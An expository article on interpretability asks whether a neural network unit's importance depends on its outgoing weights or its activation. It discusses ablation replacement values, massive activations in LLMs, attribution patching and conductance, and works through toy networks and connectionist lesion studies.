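# Whether weights or activations determine the importance of a unit in a neural network

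## Units, weights, activations and lesions

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple computing elements. These elements are called units, or neurons, by a loose analogy with nerve cells. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the output is good enough. No programmer decides what each unit does, so researchers have to investigate this afterwards. One common method, borrowed from neurology, is to remove a unit and see what goes wrong. Neurologists call such damage a lesion, and machine learning papers mostly call the deliberate version ablation.

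How active a unit is is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers have removed highly active elements from trained networks with almost no harm. In principle, a weakly active unit can also be necessary if the rest of the network multiplies its small signal by a large factor.

The harmless removals are surprising because very similar elements are indispensable in other models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA2-7B, a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text). At one stage of its computation, the model held about 40,000 numbers. Their median size was about 0.2, but up to four were far larger, the largest near 2,000. Setting these to zero lowered the model's average score on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm.

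The size of an activation does not settle what happens when it is removed, although size and importance go together in the results above. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to many more models. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, from 5.13 to 8,976.89. In Phi-4-14B, whose massive activations met the same definition, perplexity rose from 6.08 to 6.23. The team could find no clear indicator that separates the harmless cases from the ruinous ones. These activations are entries, at particular words, in the running state that a language model passes from layer to layer. They are not neurons in the usual sense, but the same puzzle applies to neurons.

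### A small network in words

Consider as an example a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. The units in its first row hold the brightness of each pixel, and its last row has one unit for "cat" and one for "dog". Between them is a middle row that includes a unit called H. Every unit in the first row connects to H, and H connects to both "cat" and "dog". Each connection has a fixed number called its weight.

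To work out H's value for a photograph, the network multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight on its arrow into H, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result, called H's activation, varies between photographs, while the weights stay fixed after training. The weights on the arrows into H are its incoming weights, and those on the arrows out of H are its outgoing weights. The outgoing weights can differ in sign, so activity in H may raise the output for "cat" and lower the output for "dog".

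The totals at "cat" and "dog" are logits, the scores for each answer before the network converts them into probabilities. The usual conversion depends only on the differences between logits, so a unit that raises both by the same amount, however large, does not change the probabilities.

The incoming weights determine when H is active, and the outgoing weights determine what effect its activity has. H's contribution to a logit on one photograph is its activation times the outgoing weight. It is easy to overlook one of these two factors. In a framework chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that presented this family of models to psychologists, Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland (1986) write that the weight of a connection determines how much effect one unit has on the next, and two pages later that the unit's degree of activation determines it. Both statements are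 correct but incomplete. For one unit with fixed weights, the effect varies with activation, and among equally active units, it varies with the weights.

### Local and distributed representation

"Distributed Representations", a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gave the field its standard distinction between two ways of storing things in a network. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The chapter stresses that this distinction applies only at the level of units, so a brain or network may still have separate regions for different kinds of work, with distributed patterns inside each region.

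Their best illustration is a set of units that must record where a dot lies on a sheet of paper. One could divide the sheet into small squares and give each square a unit. Or one could give each unit a large circular zone, let the zones overlap heavily, and locate the dot where the zones of all the active units intersect. Larger zones make the second method more accurate, because the set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a dot moving along a line crosses more edges when the zones are larger. With *n* units, zones of radius *r* and a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge in three-dimensional space with a position, a direction and an end, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The scheme fails if many dots crowd together, because the active units then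 no longer show which dot is where.

The drawback is that an observer learns little from one active unit, which shows only that the dot is somewhere in a large circle. The observer needs the combination of active units to locate the dot precisely. Much of the later pessimism about interpreting networks unit by unit goes back to this observation.

A small simulation in the same chapter shows how lesions affect a network with distributed representations. The network learned to turn 20 three-letter strings into 20 arbitrary "meanings", each a pattern over 30 output units. It did this through 20 middle units, each of which served many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. The authors then removed single middle units and ran 10,000 tests. Removing a unit typically raised the errors slightly for several words, whereas it would have wiped out one word and spared the others if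 each unit had stood for a single word. The network failed 140 of the tests, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

Selectivity, which is distinct from both schemes, is how much more strongly a single unit responds to one class of input than to others. If H averages 8 on cats and 1 on everything else, it is highly selective for cats. That does not make it a local representation of cats, because fifty other units may respond the same way, and H may also take part in a code that the experimenter never tested. Researchers have long disputed how far selective responses support a claim of local representation in the case of brain cells that seem to respond to a single person.

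### What a lesion puts in a unit's place

Removing a unit is a figure of speech. The next step of the computation still needs a number where the unit's activation used to be, and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no null value for that purpose, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. A lesion therefore overwrites the activation with some other number, the replacement value, and the experimenter has to pick one. (Some researchers damage weights instead. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) the choice between zero and the overall average made little difference, because the average weight was itself close to zero.)

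Setting a unit's activation to zero is the simplest choice, and it shows what the network does when the unit passes nothing on. Many researchers treat this as a test of whether the unit is necessary, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents ablation in general this way. But zero need not be a neutral value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for the model. If a unit's activation is near 5 on every input, the later layers never received a zero from it during training. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the activations of neurons in the language model RoBERTa. Most neurons had activations clustered around zero, but a minority did not, including one whose activations had two peaks, neither of them at zero.

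Replacing a unit's activation with its mean over many inputs keeps the typical level and removes only the variation, so it tests whether that variation matters. This helps resolve part of the puzzle about the huge activations in language models. When Owen and colleagues replaced them with their averages, perplexity on the same text stayed at 5.13 in LLaMA-2-7B and at 6.08 in Phi-4-14B. LLaMA-2-7B's performance depends on these activations being large but not on their small fluctuations, so Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases, constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Replacement with the mean does not explain why Phi-4-14B can do without the constant.

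A third option is to replace the unit's activation with the one it had on another input. This tests whether the output depends on the unit carrying information about the current input in particular. If the experimenter picks the other input at random, the method is called resampling. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it, the lesion tests whether the unit carries that difference. The copied value is one the unit produces on a real input, but it may contradict what the other units carry.

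In 2024 Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to say what a good lesion should measure. A replacement value can do harm in two ways, they argue. It deletes information that the later computation was using, which is the harm that a measure of importance should capture. It can also "spoof" the later computation, by making the network treat the input as a different one or by putting it in a state that never came up in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum they ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved without the component. Their answer, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant *a*\* that does the least damage:

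*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[ L( M(*x*; *a*), M(*x*) ) ]

Here M(*x*) is the intact model's output on input *x*, M(*x*; *a*) is its output when the component is set to *a*, L measures the gap between the two, and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input gives a smaller average gap than the best constant. A random replacement, such as resampling, is a mixture of constants, so its average gap is at least as large as that of the best constant in the mixture.

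Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model must supply "John" as the recipient. They lesioned whole blocks and attention heads (the parts that move information between words), which are larger than single units. For the median component, the damage under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under the mean. They interpret the extra damage under the other three methods as spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage from a zero lesion on this task came from inserting an unusual value rather than from losing useful information. Li and Janson concede that the optimal constant does not fully solve this problem, because any value may give later layers false information.

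The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, which predicted the next word correctly 60.05% of the time when intact. Accuracy fell to 48.03% with zero, 49.71% with the mean and 51.30% with each neuron's most common value, but to between 17.93% and 27.01% with values from random inputs. In an image model, the first three choices gave statistically indistinguishable results. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that when everything outside one small circuit was overwritten, 33% of the model's predictions were preserved with zeros and 3% with resampling. Zeroing makes the circuit look more effective than it is, because it also removes the components that made the right answer less likely.

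Comparisons between groups of units can be more robust to the choice of replacement value than the raw lesion effects are. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the neurons tied to a kind of task hurt that task more than removing other tasks' neurons did, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the value from a matched input. Ranking single units is riskier, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Using pairs of true and false statements, they measured how far each replacement value moves a unit from its activation on one statement towards its activation on the other. Copying the other statement's value always moves the unit the full distance. The distance for zero or the mean depends on the data, so setting units to zero may move one only slightly and another much further.

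### Importance and meaning

The remaining questions are what determines the size of a lesion's effect and whether the answer makes single units impossible to interpret. One argument, whose parts come from different authors, answers both. Its premises are that the damage depends on a unit's outgoing weights and not on how active the unit is, and that in a distributed representation a unit's activity means little apart from the activity of the others. Its conclusion is that studying units one by one, by watching what makes them active, is largely wasted effort.

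The first step is too strong. If a unit's activation is exactly zero on some input, setting it to zero changes nothing on that input, whatever its weights. A large weight is also not a reliable sign of importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked the individual weights of image classifiers by size and by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one list were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with about 10% if the lists were unrelated. They studied single connections rather than whole units, so the result bears on the argument only indirectly. They also warn that a connection can be important in different ways. Removing it may lower accuracy, changing its value may lower accuracy, or retraining may be unable to make up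 for its loss, and a connection that is important in one of these ways may not be important in the others.

The second step requires distinguishing a unit's importance from its meaning, which the word "role" tends to blur. Importance is what changes when the unit is removed, while meaning is what the unit responds to or what its activity brings about. A unit can have a clear meaning and no importance. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights of four language models to list the neurons and similar components that promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. Judging by their outgoing weights, all of these should help the model decide whether a statement is true. In each model, just one or two of them accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the others had no measurable effect in the intact model, and some worked against the verdict. Many of these others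 became more helpful to the verdict once the experimenters disturbed the main contributors, so even a correct finding that a unit is unimportant holds only for the network in the state in which it was tested.

An activation can also be important while having hardly any meaning. The huge activations in LLaMA2-7B appear at the first word of a text and at its first full stop or line break, and they keep nearly the same value whatever the text is about. The model cannot work without these four activations, but someone who studied only what they respond to would have found almost nothing to report and would have missed their importance.

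## The argument worked through on a small network

Arithmetic on a very small network is enough to test the claim that the damage from a lesion depends on a unit's outgoing weights and not on how active it is. The weights do determine which outputs change and in what proportions, but the claim is wrong about the size of the change, which is the product of weight and activation.

### The effect of a single lesion

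Consider any unit or output further along in the network. Before it applies its own function, it adds up what it receives:

*z* = *c* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

Here *c* is a constant, the bias, and each *wa* is the contribution of one unit in the layer before, its weight times its activation. Suppose an experimenter overwrites one activation *a* with a replacement value *b*. The term *wa* becomes *wb*. Units in the same layer do not feed into one another, so the rest of the sum stays as it was, and *z* changes by

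*wb* − *wa* = −*w*(*a* − *b*)

If the replacement value is zero, the change is −*wa*, the loss of the unit's whole contribution. With any other replacement value, the change depends on how far the activation was from that value. Both results are exact for the next layer, however complicated the later layers are. Dennis Sanger used the product *wa* to analyse networks in the late 1980s.

Deleting the unit's outgoing weights would give the same result without changing the activation, because it also takes *wa* out of every sum. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves more generally that holding a unit at a constant *b* is equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights and adding *wb* to the biases of the next layer. Because a lesion removes the product of the weight and the activation, it cannot show which of the two was responsible for the damage.

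### Three units and two answers

Suppose a network chooses between answers A and B, and its last layer before the output has three units. For one photograph, their activations are 5, 0.5 and 1. The table gives each unit's weights and the effect of setting that unit to zero. The intact network scores A at 1.5 and B at 0, which softmax converts to an 82% probability for A.

| Unit | Activation | Weights to A and B | Contributions to A and B | Scores of A and B after the lesion | A's lead | Probability of A |
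|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | −0.5, 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 2.5, −1 | 3.5 | 97% |

Removing the most active unit has little effect. Removing the least active unit, which is a tenth as active, makes B win by 1.5. Removing unit 3 widens A's lead, because that unit was reducing it. In this network, ranking the units by activation gives the reverse of ranking them by effect.

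The weights matter more in this example only because of the numbers chosen. With the same weights but an activation of 50, unit 1 would add 5 to A's lead, more than either of the other units adds or subtracts.

The sound part of the argument concerns a single unit on a single input. The unit has only one activation, which all its outgoing connections share. Zeroing unit 2 changes A's score by −0.5 × 4 = −2 and B's by −0.5 × (−2) = +1. With a different positive activation, both changes would be larger or smaller, but A would still lose twice as much as B gained. At least for units whose activation is never negative, the weights alone determine which scores the unit raises or lowers, and in what ratio. Knowing only that unit 2 has an activation of 0.5 is not enough to tell which score it raises.

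With a replacement value other than zero, the ratio still holds but the direction can reverse. Suppose that on another photograph unit 2's activation is 0, although its average is 0.5, and the other two units are unchanged. B now wins by 1.5. A zero lesion of unit 2 changes nothing, but a mean lesion adds 2 to A and subtracts 1 from B, so A wins. The weights are the same in both lesions. The mean lesion has an effect because unit 2's activation was unusually low on this photograph, and B won because unit 2 was inactive.

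Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs a network in which every unit seems decisive when its activation is replaced with one copied from another input, but dispensable when its activation is set to zero. The network has two or more identical units with a weight of 1, and activations can be negative. On one input, each unit's activation is −0.5 and the network outputs B by a margin of 1. On a second input, each unit's activation is 1 and the network outputs A. Copying any one unit's activation from the second input into the first shifts the margin by 1.5 toward A, which switches the output to A. Zeroing any one unit shifts the margin by only 0.5, so the output remains B.

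Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the part of a unit's contributions that all the scores share doesn't affect the measured damage. With two answers, the relevant weight is therefore the difference between the unit's two weights, which is 6 for unit 2. With more answers, one can subtract the unit's average weight from each of its weights and use the results.

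The effect of zeroing unit 2 on A's probability also depends on the size of A's lead. Zeroing the unit reduces the lead by 3. When the lead is 1.5, this lowers A's probability from 82% to 18%. If other units had given A a lead of 10, the same reduction would lower the probability from 99.995% to 99.91%, and an experimenter who counted wrong answers would record no effect. Unit 2 would have the same activation and weights in both cases.

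### Trading activation for weight

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn a negative total into zero and pass on a positive total unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's total by any positive *k* multiplies its activation by *k*, so ReLU(*kx*) = *k* ReLU(*x*). If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by *k* and divide its outgoing weights by *k*, its activation *a* becomes *ka* and each outgoing weight *w* becomes *w*/*k*. Its contribution to each later unit is still (*w*/*k*) × (*ka*) = *wa*. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) includes a line-by-line proof that the whole network still computes the same function.

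In the example, dividing unit 1's incoming weights and bias by 100 lowers its activation from 5 to 0.05, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 raises its weight to A from 0.1 to 10. The unit still contributes 0.5 to A on this photograph, and the network's output is unchanged on every input. Lesions also have the same effects as before, whether the experimenter replaces the activation with zero, the mean or a value copied from another input, because the mean and the copied value are also divided by 100.

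Unit 1 has gone from having the highest activation and the weakest outgoing weights to having the lowest activation and the strongest outgoing weights. A measure based only on activations would rank it first in the original network and last in the new one, while a measure based only on outgoing weights would rank it last and then first. Since the two networks behave identically, neither quantity alone can measure importance.

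A unit with an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid does not have this exact symmetry, and *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states it for networks without normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard size. The same paper shows that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn, so the two versions, though equivalent as finished networks, would not stay equivalent if ordinary training resumed.

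Asiaee rescaled the 256 units in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, multiplying each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Ranking the units by a score that combines activation and weight gave exactly the same top half before and after rescaling. With a score based only on how much the activation varies, the two top halves had an overlap of 0.346, where 1 means identical and two random halves would overlap by about 0.333.

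But training alone does not produce such extreme differences in scale. Asiaee also removed half of those units from the classifier without rescaling it first, then compared the smaller network's answers with the original's while swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed 67.5% of the time when the units were chosen using the combined score and 66.6% when they were chosen using the activation-only score, a difference too small to be reliable. The outgoing weights were presumably similar enough in size that leaving them out of the score did little harm.

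### Averages over many inputs

Researchers usually want one number for a unit's importance over a whole set of inputs. A plain average will not do, because pushes in opposite directions would cancel, so one squares the changes first. Write |*w*|² for the sum of the squares of a unit's outgoing weights. The average squared change in what the next layer receives is then

zero lesion: |*w*|² × the mean of *a*²

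mean lesion: |*w*|² × the variance of *a*

The variance is the average squared distance of the activation from its mean. The mean of *a*² equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so by this measure a zero lesion always does at least as much damage as a mean lesion. Asiaee derives the second formula for the case where the scores depend linearly on the unit, and shows that the constant that does the least damage, which Li and Janson had to search for numerically, is then the mean.

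Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 5 on every photograph, while unit 2 has activations of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often. Unit 1 has |*w*|² = 0.01, so the formulas give 0.25 for a zero lesion and 0 for a mean lesion. Unit 2 has |*w*|² = 20, so they give 8.33 for a zero lesion and 3.33 for a mean lesion. A constant unit thus has some effect under a zero lesion and none under a mean lesion, much like the huge activations in LLaMA2-7B. Some methods for shrinking language models score the models' weights in nearly the same way.

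The formulas predict changes in the next layer's input, but accuracy may not track those changes. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) removed increasing numbers of neurons from small networks that classify images of digits and clothes, replacing each neuron's output with either zero or its mean. The mean was sometimes better in the first layer. Zero was better most of the time in the second layer, even though, for any single neuron, zero changes the next layer's input at least as much as the mean does, measured by average squared change. These tests removed many neurons at once, and even a large change does not reduce accuracy if the correct class still scores highest.

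### Deep networks

When several layers lie between a unit and the output, the gradient measures the unit's effect, which no single outgoing weight can give. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation changes by a tiny amount. For unit 2 and the score of A, it is the weight, 4. In a deeper ReLU network, it is the product of the weights along each route from the unit to the output, summed over all routes except those that pass through a unit whose activation is zero.

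The input determines which units are at zero, so the gradient also depends on the input. This is another problem for the idea that weights matter and activations do not, because in a deep network the activations of other units determine which weights contribute to the gradient.

With the gradient *g* in place of the weight, the estimated effect of a lesion is −*g*(*a* − *b*). A zero lesion sets *b* to 0, so the size of the estimated effect is gradient times activation. Estimating the effects for every component of a network at once takes little compute, and researchers widely use this method, called attribution patching. But the formula is now an approximation, because it assumes that the gradient is constant between *a* and *b*.

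Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, can be inaccurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared its estimates with the measured effects in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of those effects, depending on the model and the task. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network rather than from the component itself. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by the estimate. A correction for the way the gradient changes reduced the error from 7.41% to 0.62% in the most favourable case. In one model, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the replacement values were too far from the original ones. The correction worked there only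 when applied in several smaller steps.

Saturation is one cause of error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates it with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input greatly underestimates the input's effect. *AtP* (2024) describes another cause. A unit may push the output one way directly and the other way through later layers. If the two effects almost cancel, a small error in estimating either can hide a real total effect. In two of the study's worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect.

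Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object to both of the usual shortcuts. Activation alone has no useful sign, because a ReLU's activation is never negative while its influence can go either way. Gradient times activation can be too small or too large. In one of their toy networks, a unit holds 2 and the next step caps whatever it receives at 1. The gradient is zero, and so is the score, although without the unit the output would fall from 1 to 0. For the opposite error, imagine a next step that subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero. A unit at 1.01 then gets a score of 1.01 for an output of 0.01. (They place their own example just below 1, where the gradient is in fact zero, but the point holds just above it.)

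Their alternative is conductance. One picks a baseline input, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. At each small step, one multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the gradient at that point, and then adds up the steps:

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*a*) (d*a*/d*t*) d*t*

*F* is the output, *a* is the unit's activation, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example with the cap, the unit's activation rises from 0 to 2. The output rises with it for the first half and stays flat for the second, so the conductance is 1, the correct value. If the output depends linearly on the unit, conductance reduces to the contribution formula, *w*(*a* − *b*), where *b* is the unit's activation on the baseline. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

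Conductance and lesions can disagree because a lesion changes one unit while the others keep their values. Suppose two units are both at 1, and the next step adds them and caps the sum at 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. With a baseline of zero for both, each has a conductance of 0.5. Which result better reflects a unit's importance depends on whether importance means its share of responsibility for the output or whether the output needs it.

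Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures with the drop in score when they removed filters one at a time. A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in the input. They used 100 inputs each for an image classifier and a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives the correlations.

| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
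|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gradient alone, averaged on the way from the baseline | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation was almost useless, and so was the gradient alone in the sentiment network, where it pointed the wrong way on average. The product predicted the damage best. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the product's success as partly an artefact, since removing filters one at a time is close to computing a gradient. That is a fair objection when looking for the best general measure of importance, but it does not matter for predicting lesion effects. A more serious limitation is that, for the image classifier, they checked only the ten filters that each measure ranked highest for each image, so the four figures come from different sets of filters.

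Conductance did better on another test, which measured how well a few selected filters could sort images into five classes. With five filters, conductance reached 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation.

One could still try to measure a unit's importance without using activations. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, score a unit by its aggregated weight. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from the unit to the output, then add up the products. They prove that, if no activation function has a slope steeper than 1, the output cannot change by more than the aggregated weight times the change in the unit's activation.

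The aggregated weight is only an upper limit. If a unit reaches the output by two routes whose weights multiply to 3 and −3, its aggregated weight is 6, but its actual effect is zero while both routes are open. A small aggregated weight guarantees that a unit has little influence relative to its activation, but a large one shows only that it could have a lot. The rescaling described above would change the aggregated weight. Tsang and colleagues also multiply it by a measure of the unit's incoming weights, and that product stays the same under rescaling.

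### From importance to uninterpretability

Even if outgoing weights alone determined importance, single units could still be interpreted, because anyone who has the trained network can look up those weights. If a unit has a strong positive weight to "cat" and weights near zero to everything else, its direct effect is to raise the score for "cat" whenever it is active. The premise would therefore be a reason to study a unit's outgoing weights as well as what activates it.

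The argument needs further premises about how the network's weights are arranged. One is that each important unit has weights spread over many later units with no pattern. A unit with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 to a thousand later units has |*w*|² = 10, half that of unit 2 in the example, so it could matter a good deal without having any short description. But distributed representation does not guarantee that the weights lack a pattern. In the code for a dot's position, each unit's meaning is vague but easy to state.

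The argument could also use cancellation as a premise. If the example had a fourth unit with an activation of 0.5 and weights of −4 and 2, that unit would exactly cancel unit 2's effect on this photograph. Someone who read unit 2 alone would expect a push towards A, but that push would have no net effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a good deal of cancellation in their sentiment network, where the prediction for a text was typically the sum of many positive and negative effects. But almost every one of its 256 filters pushed consistently towards either positive or negative sentiment over about 4,000 examples, so it was still possible to say what nearly all of them did.

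The same study shows how much networks differ in the number of filters that influence a prediction. In the image classifier, removing an average of 3.7 of its 5,484 filters, starting with those of highest conductance, was enough to change the prediction. In the sentiment network, a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction.

The remaining case is redundancy. Suppose the original three-unit network has a second copy of unit 2, with the same activation and weights. A now leads by 4.5. It still leads by 1.5 after a lesion of one copy, but loses by 1.5 after a lesion of both. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time and recorded only the answer would list both copies as dispensable, even though removing both changes the answer. Recording the scores would reveal each copy's effect, since each lesion reduces A's lead by 3. Someone who read the outgoing weights would also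 see that both copies favour A over B.

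## Connectionist models: measuring contributions and simulating brain damage

From the 1980s, psychologists used small neural networks, called connectionist models, as theories of how people read, speak and remember. Some measured each unit's contribution to learn how a trained network solved its task. Others damaged the networks and compared the resulting mistakes with those of patients with brain injuries. Both methods test whether weights, activations or only the two together explain what a unit does.

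### Sanger's contribution analysis

In 1989 Dennis Sanger published a method for working out what each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) was responsible for. He applied it to a small version of NETtalk, a network that learns to turn written English into speech. Shultz and Elman summarise his reasoning in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. A large weight or a high activation may contribute little if the other is small, so Sanger multiplied the two.

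He also multiplied the result by the sign of the target, which is +1 if the output unit should be on for that input and −1 if it should be off. The contribution is therefore positive when the hidden unit pushes the output toward its target and negative when it pushes the output away. For example, a hidden unit with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 4 to an output unit contributes 2 if the output should be on and −2 if it should be off.

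Calculating this for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern gives a three-dimensional array, which Sanger cut into two-dimensional slices. A slice for one output unit shows how the hidden units share responsibility for that output. A slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs that unit is responsible for, and on which input patterns. He then summarised each slice with principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated quantities with the few combinations that account for most of their variation.

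### Different units, same distinctions

At a 1993 conference, Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks built by an algorithm called cascade-correlation. The algorithm starts with inputs connected directly to outputs and adds hidden units one at a time, as needed to reduce the network's errors. Each new unit forms its own layer and receives signals from the inputs and all earlier hidden units. The direct connections from input to output account for much of the network's solution, which an analysis of hidden activations alone would miss.

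Their contribution for input *i*, sending unit *j* and output *k* is

*c*ᵢⱼₖ = *w*ⱼₖ × *a*ᵢⱼ × 2*t*ₖᵢ

Here *w* is the weight from the sending unit (an input or hidden unit) to the output, *a* is the sending unit's activation and *t* is the target. Targets in these networks are −0.5 or 0.5, so 2*t* is −1 or 1. Shultz and Elman put all the contributions into one table instead of slicing them, and extracted the table's principal components. One dimension of the table was for the output weights and the other for the input patterns.

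They tried this on three problems and trained three networks on each version of each problem. In continuous XOR, the network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and must give a positive output if exactly one of them is above 0.5. In arithmetic comparison, it must decide whether the sum or product of two digits is greater than, equal to, or less than a third number. In the two-spirals problem, it must tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on.

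The three XOR networks recruited different numbers of hidden units, and these units contributed differently to the components. But in all three networks, the 100 input pairs fell into the same four clusters, one for each combination of high or low first and second numbers. The hidden units separated these clusters jointly. The arithmetic networks also varied in detail but separated the problems by answer, and those trained on both addition and multiplication also separated the two operations.

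This gives some support to the pessimistic half of the argument. A description of the whole pattern of contributions would carry over from one XOR network to the next, but a description of what one hidden unit does would not. A unit can still have a describable role within its own network, though. In the addition networks, the hidden unit mainly separated equal from unequal answers. It wasn't necessary for the addition itself, because every unit already sums its inputs.

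The two-spirals problem led Shultz and Elman to doubt one part of Sanger's formula, the multiplication by the target. The two spirals are mirror images, so for every point (*x*, *y*) on one there is a point (−*x*, −*y*) on the other. The network's task was to tell these two points apart, but the analysis treated them as alike. The raw products for the two points have opposite signs, but so do their targets, so multiplying by the target removes the difference. Shultz and Elman also observed that a network has no access to the target when it computes an answer, since only the training procedure uses the target, to correct errors. Without the target, however, the contributions no longer show whether a unit is helping or hindering.

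A follow-up paper by Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, dropped the target and corrected a second problem, which matters more here. The earlier analysis used correlations, and calculating a correlation rescales every quantity to have the same spread. A connection's contributions are its fixed weight times a varying activation, so their spread is proportional to the size of the weight. Rescaling the contributions therefore cancelled out the size of the weight.

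Repeating the analysis without rescaling the spreads therefore shows what the weights add. No earlier version of the analysis had separated the spirals in the two-spirals problem. With the weights retained, two of one network's six components together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral. In an arithmetic network, the largest component, which accounted for 51.1% of the variation, separated "greater than" from "less than", and the next, with 20.2%, separated multiplication from addition. The version without weights had spread these distinctions over several minor components. The gain was smaller on XOR.

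The comparison is good evidence that activations alone give an incomplete picture, though "clearer" means closer to categories that the researchers already had in mind. Both papers also suggest that lesioning a unit tied to a component should impair that component's function, but neither lesions any units to test this.

### Predicting a deficit from what a unit responds to

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) lesioned units and compared the resulting damage with what each unit had responded to beforehand. They were interested in double dissociations, in which one patient fails at task A but not at task B, and another fails at B but not at A. Researchers often take this pattern as evidence that separate parts of the brain handle the two tasks.

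The team trained two types of network. One had hidden units with the usual sigmoid function, so a larger total input always gives a higher activation. The other had hidden units with a Gaussian function, a bell-shaped curve, so a unit is active only when its total input is close to a particular value. To lesion a network, the team forced one hidden unit's activation to zero on every input.

The first task was to copy a string of eight bits (the rule), except that the last three bits had to be flipped whenever the first four were 0000 or 1111 (the sub-rule). Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each and lesioned every unit in turn. In an average network, about five lesions hurt performance more on the sub-rule patterns, about four hurt it more on the rule patterns, about five hurt it equally on both, and two or three had no effect.

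For one network with Gaussian units, they inferred each unit's role from its activations, by grouping the inputs that produced similar activity and looking for what those inputs had in common. Ten units coded single bits of the input. Lesioning nine of them harmed performance on the rule patterns more than on the special sub-rule patterns, and lesioning the tenth showed no difference. Three units coded the sub-rule patterns, and lesioning any of them harmed performance on those patterns more. The last three had no interpretable role, and removing them caused no substantial deficit.

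In this network, observing what activated each unit was enough to predict fairly well what would go wrong without it, which counts against the claim that such observation is wasted effort. But the network had only 16 hidden units, and Gaussian units, which respond to a narrow range of total input, may be unusually likely to develop roles that are easy to describe.

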